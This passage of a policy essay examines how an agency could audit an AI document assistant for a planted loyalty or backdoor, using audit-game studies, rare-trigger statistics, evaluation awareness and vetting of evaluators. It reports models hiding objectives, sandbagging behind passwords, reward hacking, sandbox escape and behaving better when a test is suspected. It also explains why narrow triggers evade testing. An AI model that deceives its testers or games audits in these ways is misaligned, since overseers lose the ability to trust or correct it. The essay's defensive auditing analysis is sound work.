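In the spring of 2022, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and urged him to hand over control. Collin replied that he had been struggling with his mental health and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Investigators later suspected that the accounts belonged to the same operation because they had almost no history elsewhere. Tan kept doing good work, gained the right to change the code directly, and was publishing official releases by the spring of 2023.

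In February 2024 Tan released version 5.6.0. Anyone could read the project's source code in its public repository, but Linux distributors usually built the program from a separate release archive, which normally contains a few extra files generated for the build. Tan's archive contained an altered build script that was not in the repository. On certain Linux systems, the script extracted hidden code from two compressed test files and inserted it into the finished library. The test files were in the repository, but reviewers had no reason to study them because a compression project needs odd-looking files for testing.

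Some Linux distributions load that library as part of SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. The hidden code let the attacker run commands on such a server without logging in. It responded only to commands signed with the attacker's private key, so a tester without the key could not have triggered it by probing the server. The backdoor is a working example of the idea behind the black-box construction of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues.

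Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor in March 2024. While measuring database performance on a test version of Debian Linux, he noticed that SSH logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to the library, compared the archive with the repository, and published his findings on 29 March. The backdoor had reached test versions of several distributions but hardly any of the stable versions that most servers run, though it might have reached those too if Tan's code had been faster.

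Freund could trace the fault only because he had the code, which is a good argument for openness. But the altered script had been public for about five weeks, and distributors had built and shipped the package without comparing the archive with the repository. Tan's signature on the release was genuine. Reproducible builds would have exposed the difference only if people had built from the repository, because all builds from the archive would have contained the same backdoor.

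An agency that relies on openness should therefore find out who has examined which files. For a fully open base model, it could pay named reviewers to search the data and repeat parts of the training, then check that the file it received has the same hash as the one they examined. Model weights deserve at least as much suspicion as Tan's test files, since they too are large binary files that nobody can read line by line.

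The document assistant would fail this check even if its base model were completely open, because the contractor changed the weights afterwards and public reviewers would have examined a model that the agency doesn't run. The agency would also need the contractor's fine-tuning text, which is usually far smaller than a pre-training dataset. If it consisted of 10,000 summaries, one person spending two minutes on each could read them all in just over eight working weeks. That person would probably notice a few hundred summaries that flattered the same bidder, but might miss a bias so slight that each summary looked fair by itself.

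## Testing the finished model

The main advantage of testing the finished model is that the agency examines the weights it will run, so it can catch a fault whether it came from a poisoned web page, a dishonest engineer or an unrecorded training step. Even if the assistant learned a slight bias from text that looked fair to a reader, the bias will show up in its summaries, provided someone examines the right ones. A test can also catch accidents, such as an unintended preference for long-established firms.

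A test that finds a fault is strong evidence because others can repeat it, but the value of a clean result depends on how likely the test was to find a fault if there was one. Researchers have begun to measure that likelihood by planting faults and asking other people or AI systems to find them.

### What the tester can see

At the lowest level of access, a tester can only ask the model questions and read its answers. A tester who has the weights can also examine the model's internal activity and fine-tune a copy to see whether its behaviour changes in a revealing way. With the training data, a tester may be able to find the source of a suspicious answer.

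Earlier checkpoints help investigators work out when a fault arose. If a bias is absent from one checkpoint and present in the next, they know which stretch of training to examine. Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing at every checkpoint, and doubt that questioning the model is enough on its own for national security purposes. For the document assistant, anyone can download one useful earlier checkpoint, its base model. If the assistant favours a bidder and the base model doesn't, the bias almost certainly came from the contractor's fine-tuning.

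Papers use the names for these levels differently, which could cause trouble in a contract. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "white-box" for access to the weights, architecture and internal activity, and puts training data and source code in a separate category called "outside-the-box". *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts the training data and checkpoints as white-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) lists checkpoints under black-box access. An agency that wants the contractor's training text should therefore ask for it by name.

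Whether a tester benefits most from more access, more queries or more computing power depends on the task. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied the access, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's own model across three tasks. Access to the internals was decisive when a developer might pass off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Extra queries and computing power helped more when the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. Testing for bias between bidders is similar to the second of these tasks, so the agency might learn more from thousands of extra test files than from access to the model's internals. But both of these experiments used small classifiers, so they are only a rough guide to language models.

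The third task was to detect lies in four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The first layer of internal access gave most of the benefit. Deeper access didn't always help with kinds of lie that the auditor hadn't trained on. An agency looking for an unknown loyalty has the same difficulty, because it has no examples of the behaviour to train a detector on.

### Audit games

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues planted an objective in a model and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to find it. Developers use reward models to score a model's answers during training. The planted objective was to do whatever the model predicted reward models would score highly, even if users got worse answers. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that reward models gave such recipes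 high scores.

The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, used deceptive prompts to extract information from the model, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that a person can try to label. A tester could see which features were active when the model wrote "chocolate", then look for training documents that activated the same features. Those documents discussed the supposed preferences of reward models.

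This result was encouraging, but the teams had two advantages that an agency might lack. The odd behaviour appeared in ordinary answers, so they had something to investigate, and the training data contained documents that explained it. A backdoor with a narrow trigger would not show up in ordinary answers, and a few hundred flattering summaries in the training data would not explain the behaviour they caused.

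The UK AI Security Institute set its testers the harder problem of finding models that hide their abilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. In the game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three were harmless, but the team could give distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, to any of the five models. A second team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

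In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours. They could question the models, read transcripts and use probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity. They identified one of the two sandbaggers, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. A probe correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the distracting habits also set off probes on harmless models, so the testers didn't know which signals to trust.

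In the second phase, the testers had another 80 hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct worked example from a test restored the full ability of both sandbaggers. This exposed the one the testers had missed, but the same training sometimes also improved harmless models. The testers still got only two of the five right, slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average.

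Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and ten models, counting an easier practice round, are too few for reliable detection rates. They add that the faults were deliberate and so may have been harder to find than accidental ones. An approving body has to worry about deliberate faults, so it can't count on them being easier to find. The training method that worked best relied on tests with known right answers, and there is no single right summary of a tender.

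### Success rates in 2026

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator instead, running it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The benchmark has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it tends to deny when asked. These include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally.

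The investigator could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and a run succeeded if any of them was right.

| Tools or type of model | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Best tool, averaged over all models | 58.0% |
| Easiest type of model, averaged over tools | 51.3% |
| Hardest type of model, averaged over tools | 22.2% |

The best tool used a second AI to write many different openings, which the model then continued as raw text outside the usual chat format. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then been trained not to confess, using the more effective of two kinds of training. On those models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

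Tools that read the model's internals did worse overall than the best questioning tools, which seems to conflict with the Marks result. This is partly because the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, made poor use of their output. One model tended to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder surfaced features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code. Human experts or a stronger AI might have followed the clue.

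The case of the flattered researchers is the closest to a biased document assistant. The investigator rarely found the flattery in conversation, and reading the model's internals didn't help. It then tried a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the model treated staff of different AI companies. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. An agency could similarly have the assistant write an official's request and see which firms it mentions.

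These percentages don't measure false alarms, because all 56 models had something planted in them. An agency doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and it would also have to investigate ten guesses per run, most of them wrong.

A later method did better, but on a narrower set of models. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven of the AuditBench models it tried. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept those that showed their hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and much more often than an unaltered model did. This screening is a fair way to test the method, but it leaves out weak or irregular behaviour, which a careful attacker would presumably prefer.

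### Rare triggers

Suppose a hidden behaviour appears on a fraction *f* of inputs, and testers try *n* inputs chosen at random. Each test misses the behaviour with probability 1 − *f*, so the probability that all of them miss it is

(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| The behaviour appears on | 1,000 tests miss it | 100,000 tests miss it | 300,000 tests miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input in 1,000 | 37% | almost never | almost never |
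| 1 input in 100,000 | 99% | 37% | 5% |
| 1 input in 10 million | 99.99% | 99% | 97% |

As a rule of thumb, testers who find no failures in *n* random tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate *f* is below 3/*n*. Even a very low rate may be a concern when the system is used heavily. If the agency puts 2,000 documents a day through the assistant, a fault that affects one in 100,000 will appear about every 50 days.

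The formula also overstates what testing can detect, because it assumes that testers recognise the fault whenever it appears. If a reader notices only one slanted summary in ten, the agency needs ten times as many tests. The formula also assumes that the test files resemble the files the assistant will receive. A bidder that knows the trigger phrase can put it in its own tender, and if the phrase has never appeared in the agency's files, *f* is zero for any test drawn from them.

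*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) illustrates how little random sampling can find. A model with a planted backdoor related to Harry Potter generated 512 short texts without any prompt, and only one had any connection to the backdoor.

Targeted tests do better because they raise *f*. Suppose the assistant slants one in ten of the summaries that mention its principal. Slanted summaries may be extremely rare across all the agency's files, but the agency can take 50 tender documents, change only the bidder's name and compare the summaries. If it tries the right name, the chance that all 50 comparisons miss the bias is only about 0.5%.

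The agency doesn't know the right name, so a list of plausible principals is very useful. At 50 comparisons per name, the agency would need 1,250 comparisons to cover Banerjee's estimate of 25 high-priority principals, plus 50 for each firm that bids for the agency's contracts. A list of 2,000 names would require 100,000 comparisons, which a computer can still manage. But if chance differences in wording made 1% of innocent names look suspicious, the longer list would produce about 20 false leads, and the agency would need a second round of tests to clear them.

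Knowing the principal a model is secretly loyal to doesn't help auditors enough if the loyalty also depends on some other condition. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits with realistic access did not reliably distinguish models with narrow secret loyalties from clean ones. Detection improved when auditors knew the principal, but it stayed low.

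Testers with the weights can sometimes recover a backdoor's trigger from the model. A model may memorise the poisoned examples it was trained on, so Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner has it generate text freely and searches that text for traces of them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights, and 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%. The scanner would have trouble when the trigger rarely appears in the generated text, as with the Harry Potter model, and a loyalty that responds to the whole situation may have no fixed phrase to recover.

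The agency can also examine how fine-tuning changed the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that flagged every backdoor in its experiments. It also flagged two of six clean models, because their developers had used a lower learning rate, a setting that controls how far the weights move at each training step. A correction removed those false alarms, and the statistic still flagged every backdoored model. The method could suit the document assistant, whose base weights are public. But the agency would have to set the threshold using clean models fine-tuned in a similar way, and the contractor is the obvious source for those. The statistic would be of little use against a developer who chose the weights to carry one of the provably undetectable backdoors.

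### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. If the assistant favours a bidder only when it classifies the work as real, *f* may be close to zero in every test even if it is large in use, and running more tests of the same kind won't help.

Recent models often recognise tests. In November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, the general version, and Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the models' system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. In 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, a review of the model's internal activity suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between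 32% and 36%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi).

The effect of this awareness on the results is much less clear. cheema complains that Anthropic's card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Studies that do estimate the effect reach conflicting results.

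OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with their behavior in similar situations in real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of the test cases and 5% to 23% of the real ones. They behaved worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The researchers think this depended on what the models guessed the test was for. Models respected warnings 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should, and 23% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers say the test cases match the real ones only approximately.

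In other tests, some models behaved better when they were told, or seemed to suspect, that they were being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark reduced this to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the others.

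A good score therefore has at least two explanations. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models faced more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping a restricted environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside that environment in 3.1% of the tasks, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. The drop may well be real progress, but Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. A deliberately planted fault makes the problem worse, because an attacker can choose how the model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test.

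An agency can't simply look up how test-aware a model is and adjust the result. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that the ranking of models can change depending on which model wrote the comparison transcripts of real use, and that a prompt that reveals awareness well in one model may do no better than chance in another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

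Making the test look like real work is a better answer, though it is hard for AI agents that use many tools. OpenAI warned that a model can spot a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools give inconsistent replies. The document assistant is easier to test because it mostly reads files. The agency could take last year's tenders, change the bidders' names, mix the altered files into the ordinary queue, and have someone make sure no official acts on the summaries. The assistant would have few clues that it was being tested if the names were plausible and matched the rest of each file.

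### What official testers have published

Government testing bodies mostly measure properties other than integrity. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested GPT-5.6 before its release, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* explains that evaluators get models without their usual protections to see how someone could misuse them, for instance in cyberattacks or weapons development. Microsoft also agreed to work with the government on tests for unexpected behaviour, which could cover integrity. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, so a civilian agency might never see some of the results.

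CAISI's most relevant public report is its September 2025 evaluation, which compared three DeepSeek models with American models on ability, cost, security and political censorship. The security tests measured how easily an outsider could hijack an AI agent built on each model or persuade the model to comply with a harmful request. The DeepSeek models did much worse than the American ones on these tests. The DeepSeek models also repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives more often, a finding that concerns ideological bias. These results are useful to a buyer, but a model with a narrow backdoor could have scored well on every measure.

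The UK AI Security Institute has done more research on hidden behaviour, including the sandbagging game, but on models its own staff and colleagues had prepared. It also tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, as did Frontier Design and the non-profit evaluator METR. These testers' independence from the developers is a separate question from what they measure.

In March 2026 CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), agreed to help GSA evaluate models for USAi. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* describes USAi as a secure platform and procurement toolbox for federal agencies. According to GSA, CAISI will supply tools, advise on choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and help with hands-on testing in real federal workflows, and the two bodies will write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. Testing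 in real workflows is needed because of evaluation awareness, and a checklist could easily include the comparison of bidders' names. An agency could then repeat that comparison whenever the contractor delivered new weights.

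## Vetted teams and independent evaluators

A clean test report is weak evidence if the tester was dishonest. A tester who wanted to protect one bidder could compare the document assistant's summaries for every other bidder, find nothing, and file a report in which every line is true. Whoever signed the lineage record or read the training text could mislead the agency just as easily. Governments have long handled this problem by investigating people before trusting them with secrets. If the contractor's engineers and the testers all hold security clearances, the approving official has some evidence about the assistant, though perhaps less than it seems.

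### What a clearance covers

An applicant for a US clearance fills in a questionnaire about past addresses and jobs, relatives and contacts abroad, debts, drug use, arrests and mental health. Investigators check the answers against records and, for the higher levels, interview people who know the applicant. An official then weighs the findings against 13 published guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money problems and honesty. Some agencies add a polygraph, in which an examiner asks questions while instruments record breathing, pulse and sweating. The government used to repeat the investigation every few years but now relies mainly on continuous vetting, in which computers search criminal, financial and travel records for anything new.

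Vetting is mostly a search for weak points. A person deep in debt is easier to bribe, and a person with close family in a hostile country is easier to threaten. It is hard to say how well such facts predict betrayal, because people who fail the check are not given access to anything they could betray. A Pentagon research centre counted 209 Americans involved in espionage-related offences between 1947 and 2015. That is very few compared with the roughly four million people who hold clearances today, but the count leaves out anyone who was not caught.

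The guidelines also focus on foreign powers, crime and carelessness. An engineer who would do anything the company's founder asked, or an official devoted to the president, could answer every question truthfully and pass. This is a large gap, because a secretly loyal AI system could plausibly serve a company leader or a head of state.

### Spies who passed

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer with debts from a divorce, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in April 1985. He passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. In between, he paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of less than $70,000, and colleagues accepted his story that his wife's family was rich. The FBI arrested him in February 1994. By then, the Soviets had executed at least ten of the people he had named.

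A closer look at Ames's bank account would have exposed him years earlier. The same check would have done little to expose Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba out of conviction and took almost no money. Cuban intelligence had recruited her before she joined the agency in 1985. She passed a polygraph in 1994, and the FBI arrested her in September 2001.

Two cases don't give an error rate. In its 2003 report on the polygraph, the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, imagined testing 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, with a test more accurate than it thought likely in practice. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 honest employees. Only about one in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. If examiners relaxed the test so that only 39 honest employees failed, eight of the ten spies would pass. No comparable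 public figure seems to exist for the whole background investigation.

### Limiting what one person can do

A careful organisation therefore assumes that someone untrustworthy will pass vetting, and limits the damage that person can do. The simplest control is to give each person only the access their job requires. For example, an engineer who writes the assistant's connecting code does not need access to change its weights.

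The next control is to require two people for any dangerous step. After Edward Snowden, a contractor with an administrator's access, copied a huge number of files from the NSA in 2013, the agency's director announced a two-person rule for system administrators. AI companies have also had trouble with unreviewed changes. In May 2025 someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said the change had bypassed its normal review, and promised that employees would no longer be able to alter the prompt without review. Users noticed within hours because the replies were absurd, but a subtler change, such as an instruction to favor one company slightly, might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

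A second signature helps only if the second person understands what they are signing. American rules for nuclear weapons require each member of a two-person team to be able to recognise an incorrect act by the other. An engineer who approves 10,000 training examples after looking only at the file name does not meet that standard.

The people who check a system should also be different from the people who built it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) applies this idea to a hypothetical government project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. One team estimates the risks and a separate team manages them, and a board with legal authority from Congress can refuse permission to train a model. Staff can raise objections through a representative who keeps their names secret, and the project has to resolve each objection.

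Finally, somebody should keep a log that nobody can rewrite without detection. A common method is to include the previous entry's hash in each new entry. Changing an old entry then changes every later hash, so anyone outside the company who kept a recent hash can detect the change. But such a log can still hold false entries. Prosecutors said that in 2023 a colleague scanned the badge of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, at an office entrance while Ding was in China, so the records showed him at work. A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of stealing Google's AI secrets.

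### How many people to trust

Suppose that each of *n* people with access has a probability *p* of being compromised, and that one person's honesty has no bearing on another's. Then

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

P(at least two) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹.

Let *p* be 0.1%, which is an assumption, though it is also the rate in the National Research Council's example.

| People with access | At least one is compromised | At least two are compromised |
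|---|---|---|
| 500, independent of each other | 39% | 9% |
| 20, independent of each other | 2% | 0.02% |
| 20, with one adversary recruiting | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The first two rows strongly support combining small teams with two-person approval. Cutting the team from 500 people to 20 makes a single bad member about 20 times less likely and a pair nearly 500 times less likely. The chance of a pair falls much faster because it is roughly proportional to the square of the team's size.

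The third row keeps the same risk for each individual but drops the assumption of independence. It supposes a 1% chance that an adversary targets this particular team, and a 10% chance of recruiting each member if it does. Any one person still has a 0.1% chance of being compromised. The chance of at least one bad member actually falls by half, but the chance of two rises about thirtyfold. Two-person approval is then much weaker than the second row suggests. (The independent figures are pessimistic in one respect, since two spies who happen to work for different countries would not help each other.)

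John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling codes to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. He later recruited a Navy friend, Jerry Whitworth, as well as his own brother and son, and the ring lasted until 1985. Requiring approval from both Walker and Whitworth would have given no protection. An agency can make it harder to recruit both approvers by having one work for the contractor and the other for the agency, under different managers.

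A small team provides fewer witnesses when the threat comes from the company's leaders. If each honest employee had a 1% chance of noticing a planted loyalty and reporting it, the chance of exposure would be 18% with 20 employees and 99% with 500. This calculation also assumes that employees act independently, but a company that punishes one employee for speaking up may silence the rest. A sensible compromise is to let very few people change the weights and many more see the record of changes.

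### Who vets the evaluator

In the late 1980s the FBI assigned one of its officers, Robert Hanssen, to work on a study of possible Soviet agents inside the bureau. Hanssen was himself a Soviet agent who had first sold secrets in 1979, and the FBI did not arrest him until 2001.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a similar problem for whole institutions. CAISI, the NSA and the agencies' own testers all have good reason to check whether a model favours its developer or a foreign state. But they belong to the executive branch, and the essay argues that they have no incentive to check whether a model favours the executive.

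The executive also has a lot of influence over the companies. It buys their products, grants or withholds export licences for AI chips, enforces competition law and decides which services agencies may use. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. The essay adds that nobody would have to give an improper order, because a company that depends on an official's goodwill learns to guess what the official wants. Regular official tests of a model's behaviour give the company many clues.

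The essay's proposed solution is an evaluator under Congress, either in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending and programmes, or in a new body. It would have a legal right to test the models that government offices use, would report to Congress and would publish what it could. Until it exists, independent researchers would start testing the commercial versions, which congressional offices mostly use.

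"No incentive" is a little strong. A new administration would be very keen to find any loyalty to its predecessor in the models. Departments are also rivals, so a defence secretary might object to models that serve the secretary of state. But neither check is much use against a sitting president who has installed friends across the departments, which is the case the essay is about.

The proposal also raises practical difficulties, starting with capacity. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that private owners hold almost 80% of the world's AI computing power. A congressional evaluator would have to compete with AI companies for staff and borrow or buy its computers.

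Secrecy is harder to solve with money. The models that matter most would be those in military and intelligence systems, and intelligence agencies have long disputed how far the GAO may review their work. In 2010 Congress had to instruct the Director of National Intelligence to write rules for GAO access. An evaluator that saw only the commercial version of a model could say little about the classified one, which may have been fine-tuned further.

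Congress is no less political than the executive. It had its own technical advisory office from the 1970s, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995 after the majority changed. When one party controls both branches, committee chairs may not want to embarrass the president. The head of the GAO serves a single 15-year term, which helps protect the office from these pressures. But the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that the head of the GAO may not carry out executive functions, because Congress can remove him. The GAO could therefore probably test a model and publish an alarming report, but could not itself stop an agency from using the model.

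Another copy of the weights would also give thieves another target, and 20 more people with access would bring their own 2% chance of including a bad member. The essay warns that access for testing can be used to shape a model's behaviour, and that applies to a congressional evaluator too. The agency can limit this danger by giving the evaluator a copy whose hash matches the model in use and withholding the power to change the original. A corrupt evaluator could then steal the weights or suppress a finding, but could not plant anything in the original.

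The Foundation for American Innovation hopes AI companies will welcome such tests, because a company under pressure to add a hidden loyalty could truthfully reply that testers would catch it. The *AuditBench* results suggest that current methods are not good enough for that reply to be true.

### Other ways to choose the checkers

Several other arrangements are under discussion or already in use. Each leaves a different loyalty that the checkers would have little reason to report.

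| Who checks | Who chooses them | Least likely to report a loyalty to | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive-branch testers | The executive | The president or senior officials | Testing models now |
| Evaluator under Congress | Congress | Congressional leaders | Proposed |
| Evaluators embedded in AI companies | The developer | The developer's leaders | Working at Anthropic; pilots agreed at OpenAI |
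| Outside auditors under the White House accord | The developer | The developer's leaders | Pledged, without a common standard |
| Federally funded research centres | The Defense Department | The president or senior officials | Proposed |
| Teams from rival parties or states | Each side | Anyone all the sides favour | Used for ballots and arms control |

#### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives reasons for such access. Outsiders used to get a model shortly before its release, but by then the model may already have done harm inside the company, for instance by trying to poison the training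 of its successor. The company's own monitoring also matters, and nobody can assess it from the finished model. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, hoped to do embedded evaluation itself, so it had an interest in the paper's conclusion.

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and conceded that no standards yet existed for what evaluators may see or how they report it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already had a joint business group, and a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence, including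 owning no shares in Anthropic, among its requirements for evaluators. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it still has business with Anthropic to lose.

The arrangement with METR goes further. Six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic and can see roughly what its own risk assessors see, except for customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other partners start with fewer rights. SecureBio, which reviews the sections on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

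Six people is a small team. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. His concern is reasonable, but six people who can choose where to look may still deter someone who can't predict what they will read.

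OpenAI moved more slowly and gave less. In October it dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, which carries CNBC's reporting. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outsiders, and embedded evaluators depend on such conversations.

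OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first assessors. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire will study the models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the agreements overall but says they fall short of what Altman promised.

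The terms for the other two support him. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff get six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models and a selection of OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends, may ask for redactions, and does not let Transluce publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. But Transluce takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and gives its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

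Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports, citing TechCrunch, that they may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although Apollo can suggest names. Mowshowitz quotes another condition, that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so in its report. An approving official should look for any such statement first, since a refusal could be more informative than several pages of results. By 4 December there was already a dispute. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a firm conclusion.

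A more basic problem is that Apollo's investigation may not cover every secret loyalty. Apollo is investigating whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions. That would include a model corrupted by an intruder or a rogue engineer, but might not include one that secretly served the chief executive on the chief executive's orders. Embedded evaluators could still find evidence of such a loyalty, because they see training data and records that no customer sees, and they would be more likely to find it if asked to look. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to prove them false. A government could ask for one more claim, that nobody has trained the model to favour an undisclosed party, and insist that the evaluators choose whom to interview about it.

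#### The accord's auditors

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Kumari's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: the company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

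The accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also fails to say who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls, then audit them within a narrow scope and issue a favourable report. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points out.

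Under the accord, the outside auditor judges the controls. That could be quite valuable for integrity if, for example, the auditor checked that no one person could change the weights, and tried to change them using a senior manager's account. But this audit would not search the model for a hidden loyalty, and an agency should not treat it as such a search. OpenAI counts its November pilots towards its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so the two arrangements partly overlap for OpenAI.

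#### Published criteria and research centres

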